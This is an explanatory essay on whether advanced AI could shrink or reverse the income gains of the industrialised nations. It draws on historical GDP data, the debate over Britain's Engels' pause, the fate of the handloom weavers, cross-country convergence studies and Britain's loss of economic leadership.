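# Will advanced AI reduce or reverse the economic gains that industrialisation brought to leading countries?

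## What would it mean for AI to reduce or reverse the gains from industrialisation?

Industrialisation is the shift of an economy from farming and handicraft to production with machines in factories. It began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and had reached western Europe and North America by the mid-nineteenth. Before industrialisation, incomes in most of the world had grown slowly or not at all. The countries that industrialised early became several times richer than the rest, and most are still among the richest.

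Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring economic gains to the countries that lead in it, as industrialisation did. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published by the White House, examines whether AI could open a second gap between nations like the one that industrialisation opened. Others worry that AI and robots will take over so much work, or spread to so many competitors, that the countries that led industrialisation will lose part of what they gained from it. Much depends on how capable AI becomes. Here, advanced AI means AI that can do most economically valuable tasks, with robots for the physical ones.

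### What industrialisation did to incomes

The usual measure of these gains is gross domestic product (GDP) per head, which is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden have reconstructed it back to 1820 for the main regions of the world. Their figures, in 2011 US dollars, adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries.

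| | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,306 | 5,829 | 11,061 | 37,334 |
| United States | 2,674 | 4,803 | 15,240 | 53,015 |
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 3,301 | 7,263 | 38,511 |
| East Asia | 1,089 | 989 | 1,122 | 15,698 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 850 | 1,070 | 6,991 |

Output per person rose about elevenfold in Britain and twentyfold in the United States. The early figures are rough estimates that historians piece together from tax records, censuses and wage data. Bolt and van Zanden rate the 1820 figures as moderate in quality at best.

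Historians call the widening income gaps that came with this growth the Great Divergence. Between 1820 and 1950, income per head tripled in western Europe but barely rose in East Asia. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, estimate that the richest countries had about five times the income of the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times in 1950, and they attribute the change to rapid industrialisation.

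Scholars disagree about when the gap first opened. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose 2000 book popularised the term, argued that the most advanced parts of China and Europe were still roughly level around 1800. Bolt and van Zanden find that western Europe was so far ahead by 1820 that its lead must predate the factories. They point to the North Sea region, where GDP per head tripled between 1347 and 1820. On either view, the gap grew much larger afterwards, but it has since narrowed. East Asian income rose fourteenfold between 1950 and 2016, which cut western Europe's lead over the region from more than six to one to about two and a half to one.

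### From a productive country to richer people

The phrase "the leading country gets rich" combines three claims: that high productivity raises the country's income, that this income reaches its ordinary residents, and that the country's gains either make other countries richer or come at their expense. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

Imagine a country whose 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so here it is $100,000 per worker. It can rise because workers get more equipment, or because people find better ways of using the labour and equipment they already have. Economists measure the second effect as total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that additional labour and capital do not explain. The standard accounting is:

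growth of output per worker = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker)

If equipment per worker grows by 5%, capital's share of income is 40% and output per worker grows by 3%, then equipment accounts for two percentage points of the growth in output per worker and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for one.

Higher productivity raises GDP, which counts production within a country, whereas national income counts what the country's residents earn at home and abroad. If a country's GDP is $10 million, foreign owners of its factories earn $1 million of that, and its residents earn $300,000 on assets abroad, its national income is $9.3 million. The difference could matter a good deal with AI, because a country may host data centres owned by foreign firms, which raise its GDP while much of the profit goes abroad.

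What a country's income can buy also depends on its terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. A country that sells tractors at $50,000 and buys oil at $50 a barrel gets 1,000 barrels for each tractor. If competition halves the price of tractors, the country gets 500 barrels, even though its factories are as productive as before.

How much of national income reaches ordinary residents depends largely on the labour share, the part that workers receive as wages and benefits. If workers receive $6 million out of a national income of $10 million, the labour share is 60%. The real wage is pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy, so a 5% rise in pay when prices rise by 3% is a real gain of about 2%. Provided those prices move in line with the prices of what workers produce, the two ideas fit together simply:

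average real wage = labour share × real national income per worker

Suppose AI raises income per worker by half, and the labour share of income starts at 60%. Average pay would fall only if that share dropped below 40%. A smaller drop would slow wage growth without making wages fall.

The elasticity of substitution and rent also help explain why the share moves. The elasticity of substitution measures how much producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and machines' share of total costs falls. If firms use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and machines' share rises while labour's falls. Rent is income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. An AI company that would stay in business on $10 million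 a year, but earns $25 million because it has no close rival, collects $15 million in rent.

Wages have not always kept up with output. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, divides the last four centuries in Britain and the United States into four phases and finds that output per worker grew in all of them. But the average real wage was flat during the decades of the British Industrial Revolution known as Engels' pause, and American employees' average income has barely risen since 1973. Besides earning wages, residents own homes, shares and pensions and receive benefits and public services, so the test has to be their real income, with wages as the largest part for most people of working age.

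In the table above, Asian incomes stagnated for more than a century while the industrial leaders pulled away, but later rose very fast while the leaders kept getting richer, so one country's gain does not require another's loss. Followers can copy a leader's technology and buy its cheaper goods, but they can also lose their markets to the leader.

### "Reduce" and "reverse"

AI would *reduce* the gains from industrialisation if people in the leading countries kept getting richer, but more slowly or with more of the benefit going to a few. It would *reverse* them if the real incomes of most residents fell, or if a leading country's national income fell in absolute terms. A reversal need not take incomes back to their 1820 level, which in the United States would require a 95% fall in GDP per head from 2016.

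Suppose a country's average income is $60,000 and its typical resident receives $50,000. Over ten years, AI raises the average to $90,000. If the typical resident then receives $52,000, the country has grown much richer but most people have gained little, and the gains count as reduced. If the typical resident receives $45,000, the gains count as reversed, even though GDP has grown substantially.

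A country can fall in rank without becoming poorer. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that the United States overtook Britain in GDP per head around 1880, and British GDP per head has since risen about sixfold. A forecast that China or any other country will overtake the United States therefore does not by itself imply that Americans will be worse off.

### How much could AI add to output?

Estimates of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of several hundred. The Council of Economic Advisers collected nine of them in January 2026, including work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Cristian Alonso, Iñaki Aldasoro and Robin Hanson and by the bank Goldman Sachs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews others, including one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Most of the estimates are for GDP, but Aghion and Bunel's is for total factor productivity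 (TFP).

| Estimate | Effect | Points of growth a year (approx.) | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after 10 years | 0.1–0.2 | AI can profitably take over few valuable tasks |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP 7% higher after 10 years | 0.7 | Firms adopt AI widely |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Faster TFP growth | 0.5–1.3 | Share of tasks that pay to automate; speed of adoption |
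| Alonso and colleagues, 2022 | US GDP 4.7–19.5% higher in the long run | No fixed horizon | Highest if AI replaces mainly unskilled labour |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, 2024 | US GDP 20–45% higher after 10 years | 1.8–3.8 | AI affects every sector at least somewhat |
| Hanson, 2001 | GDP grows by 45% a year | 45 | AI can do every human task |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, and the council's January table makes them easier to confuse. It lists Hanson's figure as "≥45%" in a column of effects on the level of GDP, though a note below says the figure is not a level. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a later version, no longer includes the number in that column. An economy that is 45% larger after ten years has grown by about an extra 3.8% a year, while one that grows by 45% every year is about 41 times larger after ten years.

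The low estimates come from multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the saving on each, so large gains on particular tasks can still produce a small total. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most experiments in real workplaces show productivity gains of 15–30% on the tasks studied. If such tasks made up 5% of the value of output, the whole economy would gain between 0.75% and 1.5%, which is close to Acemoglu's range. His result also depends on investment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports his estimates of the ten-year gain as 0.93–1.16% with modest investment and 1.40–1.56% with an investment boom.

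The weak point is the share of tasks, which depends on the economist's judgement, at the time of the estimate, of what AI could do and what firms would adopt. Aghion and Bunel likewise start from the tasks that GPT-4, a model released in 2023, could perform with supporting software. Neither figure is much use for predicting the effects of advanced AI. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which surveys this literature, calls existing estimates generally conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI is treated as one more kind of information technology. For comparison, the council cites a 2010 study estimating that the whole IT revolution raised US GDP by about 14%.

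The council has a different objection to the lowest figures. AI-related investment added 1.3% to US GDP, at an annualised rate, in the first half of 2025, and the council takes this as "seemingly ruling out" the bottom of the range. This inference is weak because, as the council's own footnote explains, the 1.3% is the effect of the investment before any productivity gains arrive. Acemoglu estimates how much more the economy will produce after a decade of AI use, and a country can spend heavily on equipment that adds little.

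Explosive growth needs a different assumption, in Hanson's case that machines can do everything workers do. A shortage of labour then no longer limits production, and owners can reinvest output in more machines, which produce more output. If AI also does research, TFP grows faster. Karger and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which the growth rate itself then keeps rising. They also cite a 2024 paper in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

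The main economic objection is that the tasks AI has not automated would limit growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes recent models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest. In the extreme case, every product needs a fixed amount of every task. If AI then does half the work at no cost and all workers move to the other half, output doubles and stops growing. If AI does 90%, output rises tenfold. The limit disappears only when AI does every task, which is why forecasts that assume AI will do all tasks differ so much from those that assume it will do most. However, the paper also mentions another 2026 model that allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

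Most forecasters expect nothing so dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey by Karger and colleagues, run between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, against a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0%. Even when told to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast growth of no more than 3.5% by 2050. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports the researchers' suggestion that historical data on the survey screen may have anchored the answers too closely to the past. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

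A high growth rate also wouldn't determine who gains. Karger and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Korinek in which AI outperforms most workers. In that model, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the proceeds. By the definitions above, that would be a reversal for anyone who lives mainly on wages.

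## Did workers in the first industrial country gain, and how soon?

In Britain, the first country to industrialise, workers were far better off in 1900 than in 1780, but most of the improvement came after about 1840, some seventy years after mechanised spinning began. Historians mostly agree that real wages grew more slowly than output in the early decades, but they disagree about how large the gap was and who gained from it.

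### Sixty slow years

In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen compared estimates of output per worker with the historian Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' real wages.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

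Wages were flat between 1800 and 1830, while output per worker grew by 0.63% a year. Wages then grew by 0.86% a year until 1860, still slightly slower than output per worker, and by 1.61% a year from 1860 to 1900, faster than output per worker. The profit rate, a year's profit as a percentage of the capital that earns it, rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half over the same period and took until 1900 to recover.

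Family living standards may have risen even less than wages. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) adjusted earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of urbanisation, and estimated that the living standard of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Other historians are more optimistic. Gregory Clark calculated that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Much of the dispute is about the prices of what workers bought. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen built a new price index from the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* reports that real income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860, while the share going to the poorest 65% fell only from 29% to 25%, so their average income rose by over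 70%. But that period includes two decades of fast wage growth after 1840, so the figure is a poor guide to how someone who worked from 1800 to 1840 fared.

### Why pay fell behind in Allen's model

Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. It starts from a production function, an equation that gives the economy's output from its inputs:

output = f(A × workers, capital, land)

Here A stands for technology that multiplies what a worker can do. If A doubles, one worker does the work of two, so the number of "effective" workers is A times the actual number. Each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, which is more when that input is scarce relative to the others.

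Property owners determine how fast capital grows. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen has all investment come out of profits and rents:

investment ÷ national income = (0.196 × profits' share) + (0.138 × landowners' share)

If profits and rents are each 20% of national income, the country invests about 6.7% of its income. If profits are 40% and rents 12%, it invests about 9.5%. In this model, an economy can invest more only if income first moves towards the owners of capital.

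The need for more capital arose after 1800. Technology raised A by 0.4% a year in the late eighteenth century and by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, when the workforce was also growing quickly. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) disputes much of Allen's account but gives growth rates for the workforce and the capital stock. If we add Allen's rates for technology to Crafts's rates for the workforce and compare the total with the growth of capital, we can see a capital shortage develop and then begin to ease.

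| Growth per year | Effective workers | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which Allen puts at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, a 2% fall in capital per effective worker raises the return on capital by about 10% relative to the pay of an effective worker, so capital's share of income rises. Each actual worker supplied more effective labour every year, but each unit of it earned less, so pay per worker stayed roughly flat. Allen argues that the elasticity was so low because every new urban job needed its own housing and infrastructure, and because employers in most trades had little choice about how much equipment to use.

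Higher profits financed more investment, which rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Around the middle of the nineteenth century, capital caught up with what the new technology required, and from then on productivity growth raised wages.

Allen fitted the model to income shares in only two years, 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduces both the stagnation and the date at which wages took off. It also tracks wages fairly well up to 1913, even though it leaves out the cheap American grain that reached Britain after 1870, so cheap food was probably not the main reason for the recovery. The model's weak point is the elasticity, which Allen derived from the change in income shares between those two years. If labour's share did not fall, the case for this mechanism is much weaker.

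### Crafts's reply: the price of cloth and the price of bread

Crafts argues that labour's share hardly changed. Calculating that share from real wages and real output requires adjusting both with the same prices, but Allen adjusted wages with the prices of what workers bought and output with the prices of what the country produced. A better index of output prices became available only in 2015.

The choice of prices matters a great deal when the prices of what workers make and what they buy change at different rates. Suppose a weaver makes cloth worth £100 a year and earns £50, all of which goes on bread and rent. Thirty years later the weaver makes 40% more cloth, cloth is 20% cheaper, and bread and rent cost the same.

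| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth produced, at the old price | £100 | £140 | +40% |
| Cloth produced, at the current price | £100 | £112 | +12% |
| Money wage | £50 | £56 | +12% |
| Real wage, using the price of cloth | £50 | £70 | +40% |
| Real wage, using the price of bread and rent | £50 | £56 | +12% |

The weaver receives half the value of the cloth in both years, so the employer's share has not grown. But output has risen by 40% and the weaver's living standard by only 12%. The people who buy the cheaper cloth get the rest of the benefit.

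Crafts finds a milder version of this in Britain as a whole. The first three rows below set 1770 at 100.

| | 1770 | 1800 | 1820 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 113.8 | 115.9 | 143.9 | 164.1 |
| Real wage, producers' prices | 100 | 104.2 | 112.2 | 139.8 | 167.1 |
| Real wage, consumers' prices | 100 | 109.3 | 111.6 | 127.1 | 154.7 |
| Labour's share of income | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

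Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860. But landowners' share fell from 22% to under 9%, so industrialists gained mainly at the expense of other rich people. Crafts also revises Allen's estimate of the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 down from 46% to 39%.

The evidence on labour's share leans towards Crafts. Allen had already checked whether price changes explained the fall in labour's share, and found that the share still fell in current money, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Allen's later work, using contemporary tables of income by social class, puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

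The correction makes less difference to living standards, because they depend on what workers' pay will buy. Pay bought 27% more in 1840 than in 1770, while output per worker rose by 44%. Some of the gap probably went to foreign customers, because machines were rapidly making Britain's cotton cloth exports cheaper. Britain's terms of trade fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so by 1840 a given quantity of exports paid for little more than half as many imports as in 1801.

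### Longer years, more people and crowded towns

Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object that many long-run wage series multiply a day's pay by an assumed 250 days of work, and so miss any change in the number of days worked. They instead collected 6,800 payments to English men on yearly contracts between 1260 and 1850, and added an estimate for the board and lodging that often came with the job. According to Crafts, their series shows real earnings growing by 35% between 1780 and 1840, about three times Feinstein's figure. Humphries and Weisdorf find that labour's share fell below 60% during early industrialisation and then recovered to 65%, so there is still a pause in their data, but a weaker one.

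However, men worked more days for this money. Humphries and Weisdorf compare yearly with daily pay to work out how many days a day labourer had to work to match a yearly income. The number rises from under 150 in the Middle Ages to over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. If yearly income rises by 35% while days worked rise by 20%, daily pay rises by only 12.5%. Allen acknowledges that longer hours may also account for some of the growth in output per worker.

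The yearly series also has weaknesses. Humphries and Weisdorf use farm workers to represent all unskilled men, and assume that men hired by the day earned about as much over a year as men hired by the year. They test the second assumption and find that a moderate pay gap would not change the trend much. Their criticism of the 250-day year applies less to Feinstein's index, which, as Crafts points out, measures earnings rather than daily rates.

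The early wage record looks better when population growth is taken into account. Population growth tripled from 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the economy before industrialisation could support population growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. By those estimates, the additional people would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but wages rose by nearly 12%. New technology may therefore have prevented a large fall in workers' living standards, even though those standards improved little in this period.

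Population growth is also important in Allen's model. When he runs the model without it, wages rise almost in step with output and the pause disappears, because owners no longer have to equip so many new workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so rapid population growth held wages back only while capital was short.

Wage figures also leave out much of what industrialisation did to health. Death rates were higher in the crowded industrial towns than in the countryside, so a family that moved for better pay faced a greater risk of illness and early death. Allen links the state of the towns to the shortage of capital, because Britain spent little on building its cities and the urban environment suffered. Feinstein's adjustment for the costs of urbanisation covers some of this harm, but a money figure cannot easily include the loss of a child.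 If anything, the wage series overstate how much life improved for workers who moved to the towns.

### The handloom weavers

An average wage can also hide the ruin of a whole trade. At first, cheap machine-spun yarn made hand weaving a very good job. According to Crafts, weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms spread, and by 1830 weekly pay was back to 75 pence. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers remained.

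In 2021 Allen proposed a new explanation for the pause in average wage growth, centred on workers in the hand trades. Handloom weavers made up about a tenth of the male workforce in 1820. Many stayed in the trade as their earnings collapsed, and those who left often moved into other hand trades, such as stocking knitting, and pushed down pay there too. These losses offset rising wages in building and the cotton mills, so the average stayed flat until factories had replaced most of the hand trades.

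This account differs from the 2009 model in a way that matters for policy. The 2009 model has a single average wage, which investment eventually raises. In the later account, investment in factories initially harms hand workers, and the average wage recovers as their trades disappear. Both could be partly true, but only the later account explains why some workers prospered while others fell into poverty.

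New kinds of work did appear, though they were little help to a 50-year-old weaver. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

### Has there been a second pause?

Allen sees a parallel between the British pause, which the 2021 study dates to 1770–1840, and the flat average pay of American workers since about 1970. Factories replaced cottage industry in the first period, and services replaced factories as the main employer in the second. By Allen's measure, American workers' share of national income fell from 56% in 1970 to 46% in 2016.

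The move from factories to services was hard on men without much training. In 1972 an American man with a full-time, semi-skilled factory job earned about $49,300 a year, adjusted for inflation. In 2017 a man with a full-time, low-skilled service job earned about $39,400, or 20% less. Women's full-time pay in low-skilled services rose by 22% over the same years.

There are good reasons to doubt that average pay was flat in this second period. Allen's American series counts wages and salaries but not benefits such as employers' payments for health insurance and pensions. The size of the fall in labour's share also depends on the measure. Humphries and Weisdorf cite an estimate that the share fell from 65% to 60% after the early 1980s, and note that a fall of this size is well within the range of the past six centuries.

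Britain fits the pattern poorly. By Allen's own figures, average real earnings rose by 80% between 1971 and 2011, although output per worker slightly more than doubled. Production workers' earnings rose by only 14%, while those of managers and professionals rose by 93%. The evidence is therefore stronger for growing inequality among workers than for a second general pause.

The causes of job loss also differ. Early factories displaced weavers by making much the same cloth more cheaply. Allen attributes much of the recent loss of factory jobs to rising manufacturing productivity combined with a shift in spending towards services such as hospital care. American output per factory worker rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2016, but demand for manufactured goods grew too slowly to keep those workers employed. The period after 1970 is therefore a weaker precedent for machines that take over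 existing work directly.

### How good a guide is Britain to AI?

Crafts concludes that Britain's Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for rapid, labour-saving technology. By his main method, total factor productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year before 1830. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year only between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his engine. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of the workforce, so machines did not directly threaten most workers' jobs.

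The British record still helps show how long gains can take to reach workers. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 by 1840, so a delay that looks short in a chart of economic growth can take up most of a working life. Steady shares of national income also did not protect the weavers. A technology that spread faster and across more occupations could put workers in many trades in the weavers' position at once, and leave the next generation less time to train for something else.

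We cannot infer from Britain's eventual recovery that wages would recover again. In Allen's 2009 model, wages rose once owners had accumulated enough capital, because the new mills, railways and houses could not replace the people who worked with them. Advanced AI and robots could do those people's work too. Owners could then keep investing without needing more workers, and their investment might not raise wages at all.

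## Must a country lead in productivity to be prosperous?

A country can be prosperous without having the world's highest productivity. Britain kept getting richer after the United States overtook it, and other industrial countries grew rich without ever leading. But falling behind still harmed Britain, and many poor countries have never come close to catching up.

### Sixteen countries over a century

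*Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (Baumol, 1986) compares sixteen industrialised countries between 1870 and 1979, using estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The table gives total growth in five of them and the yearly average each total implies.

| | Output per hour worked | Average per year | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | +398% | 1.5% | +221% |
| Britain | +585% | 1.8% | +310% |
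| United States | +1,080% | 2.3% | +693% |
| Germany | +1,510% | 2.6% | +824% |
| Japan | +2,480% | 3.0% | +1,661% |

Among the sixteen countries, productivity grew most slowly in Australia and Britain, the early leaders, and fastest in Japan, which started last. In 1870 an hour's work in Australia produced about eight times as much as one in Japan. By 1979 the United States led, and an hour's work there produced about twice as much as one in Japan, which was still last. Economists call this narrowing of the gap "convergence".

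Britain grew much richer after its economic leadership began to erode around 1870, because even slow growth adds up over a century. An hour's work there produced almost seven times as much in 1979 as in 1870. Output per head rose about fourfold, even though the average working year shrank by nearly half. Baumol remarks that Americans would think their future very rosy if someone forecast the same for them.

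The United States also kept its productivity lead for decades even though its growth was middling by international standards. Between 1899 and 1913, when it was already ahead, its productivity grew more slowly than that of Sweden, France, Germany, Italy or Japan.

Baumol summed up the pattern in a regression, an equation for the line that best fits the sixteen countries:

growth of output per hour (% a year) = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per hour in 1870)

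Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the numbers work if output per hour is in 1970 US cents. The equation gives growth of 3.0% a year for a country that produced 20 cents an hour in 1870, and about 2.0% for one that produced 80 cents. Over 109 years, the ratio between their output per hour would fall from 4 to about 1.3. The starting level alone accounts for 88% of the variation in growth among the sixteen countries. The equation predicts about a tenfold rise in American productivity, and the actual rise was about 20% larger.

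### Did the choice of countries produce the result?

Paul Romer, an economist who studies long-run growth, objected that the sixteen countries were already known to have succeeded. Japan is in the sample, but countries that were equally poor in 1870 and stayed poor are not. Argentina, which still had a fairly high income in 1950, is missing too. A sample chosen this way will show convergence even if countries in general do not converge. The economist Bradford De Long made the same criticism in 1988.

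Baumol replied with data on 72 countries from 1950 to 1980. This time he selected countries that were already rich in 1950, regardless of how they fared later, and they still converged, though less strongly. This strengthens his case, but the data cover only three decades, and Europe and Japan spent part of that time recovering from the war.

Baumol himself also lists statistical problems with the regression. Maddison estimated the 1870 levels by projecting backwards from later ones with estimated growth rates, so the two sides of the equation are not independent. Errors in the 1870 figures also create false convergence. If a country really produced 50 cents an hour but the estimate is 40, it looks poorer at the start than it was, and its later growth looks about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. Errors of this size could exaggerate the pattern but could not have created it, because Japan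 outgrew Australia by about 1.5 points a year.

The most serious limit of this evidence is that poor countries did not catch up. Across all 72 countries, those with lower incomes in 1950 grew no faster than the rest. Income per head rose by 3.1% a year in the industrialised market economies and by only 1.5% in the low-income ones. Baumol suggests that differences in products and education were part of the reason. A country that makes no cars gains little from a better car-building robot in Japan, and a country with few trained workers will struggle to copy one. His evidence therefore supports the claim that countries which already had industry and schools did not need to lead in order to grow.

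### Have poor countries begun to catch up?

For a few years, poor countries appeared to be catching up with rich ones. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) tested whether countries that were poorer at the start of a decade grew faster during it. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At that later rate, a four-to-one income gap would take about a century to narrow to two to one.

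*Converging to Converge?*, a comment by other economists, attributes the study's result to a failure to control for lasting, unmeasured differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues respond that such controls remove the differences that a study of convergence is meant to examine. They also acknowledge that the change could be temporary.

The evidence since then favours the doubters. The economists Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, who had announced a return of convergence in 2021, withdrew the claim in January 2026 in *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. *Is GDP a kind of factory?* reports that they now find the trend has reversed. It also reports the writer David Oks's explanation that China's building boom raised the incomes of countries that sold it copper, iron, soybeans and oil, and that their growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. Commodities may not fully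 explain the trend towards convergence, because Kremer and colleagues had found that it survived when they left out resource-rich countries. But the gap has widened again for the poorest countries. The World Bank calculates that the difference in income per head between low-income and advanced economies grew by about 10% between 2019 and 2025.

China is still catching up. Its GDP per head rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to interest.co.nz. Because China and India are so large, their growth can hide what happens elsewhere. Using data for 1990 to 2024, the Global Development Institute finds that the apparent convergence turns into divergence when those two countries are left out.

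A narrowing gap can also mean that rich countries have weakened. In *Convergence from Above*, Imam (2026) estimated the income that each country's investment, population and skills could sustain, and found that countries above that level tended to grow slowly afterwards. Imam attributed close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to slow growth among countries near the top. The paper's examples include Japan's stagnation after the early 1990s. The estimate depends on a rough measure of sustainable income, but it is still a good reason not to treat all convergence as progress by poorer countries.

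### What Britain lost and what it kept

Britain is the clearest case of a country that lost the lead and stayed rich. Baumol assembled most of the relevant figures.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing exports | 43% (1880) | 9% (1973) |
| Volume of exports, 1870 = 100 | 100 (1870) | 1,030 (1979) |
| Unemployment | 4.7% (1873–1913) | about 3% (1952–73) |
| Rank among the sixteen for share of workers in industry | 1st (1870) | 4th (1979) |
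| Real wages compared with Germany's | 2.5 times (about 1860) | 0.6 times (1980) |

World trade grew so fast that Britain's exports rose tenfold even as its share of world markets fell by almost four-fifths. Slow productivity growth did not cause mass unemployment over this period, although the unemployment rate rose sharply after 1973.

A country with lagging productivity can still export, because its wages and currency fall relative to those of its competitors. Its workers keep their jobs, but they earn less than they would have with faster growth and pay more for imports. The last row of the table shows that British workers went from earning far more than German workers to earning far less. The wage estimate for 1860 is very rough, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

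This decline had two stages with different causes. In the first, the United States pulled ahead. British output per head had grown by about 2% a year in the two decades after 1851, according to Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of the British economy* (2022). Growth slowed to little more than 1% a year between 1873 and 1899, and to 0.84% a year up to 1914.

In the second stage, Britain's European neighbours overtook it. Britain grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than ever before (Crafts, 2017, *The Postwar British Productivity Failure*). But over the same period, West Germany's GDP per head rose from 62% of Britain's to 109%, and France's rose from 75% to 107%. Some of this was ordinary catching up, but after allowing for that, Crafts estimates that British growth fell short by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which left incomes almost 20% lower by 1973 than they could have been.

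That 20% is the better measure of the harm Britain did to itself. Crafts blames poor management, bad industrial relations and, above all, weak competition. Tariffs on manufactured goods still averaged 14.5% in 1960, and price-fixing was common, so badly run firms survived. Several unions often bargained separately within one firm, which made investing in new equipment risky, because workers could claim a share of the profits once the firm had spent the money. Britain had lost first place half a century earlier, so losing it cannot explain this failure.

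However, industrialising first may have indirectly hurt Britain in 1960, even though it may have helped in 1850. Crafts traces both the craft unions and shareholders' weak control over managers to the way Britain first industrialised. Countries that industrialised later had institutions that suited the post-war decades better.

### Why American mass production did not suit Britain

Many people at the time blamed the first stage on complacent factory owners who would not adopt American methods. Their favourite example was cotton spinning. British mills mostly used the mule, a machine that drew out and twisted the yarn, then wound it in a separate step. American mills preferred the ring frame, which did all of this continuously. Wright (1999) reports in *Can a Nation Learn?* that in 1907–8 rings made up 82% of American spindles and only 16% of British ones.

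The mule was a sensible choice for Britain. It needed a skilled spinner, and Lancashire, the centre of the industry, had plenty of them at moderate wages. The mule could also handle many kinds of cotton and yarn, which suited mills that sold to customers worldwide. The ring frame needed less skill but worked best on long runs of standard yarn. Works in Progress cites research by the economic historian Tim Leunig, who found that British mills installed rings where they were profitable, and that Lancashire's mule spinners were 10% more productive than New England's ring spinners.

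Mass production as a whole had the same problem. American manufacturers had cheap fuel and raw materials, a huge home market and few skilled workers. They built special-purpose machines that ran fast, used materials freely and produced large numbers of identical goods. British manufacturers had plenty of skilled workers but expensive materials, and foreign tariffs kept them out of much of the European market. Even in 1938–9, Ford's British company paid 50% more for steel than its American parent. Britain did better in trades such as shipbuilding, where customers ordered individual designs and success depended on experienced workers.

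Better decisions would have done little to prevent the first stage of Britain's decline. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calculated that even perfect use of Britain's investment would have raised income by only 7.3% between 1870 and 1913. By contrast, Crafts calls the second stage an avoidable failure.

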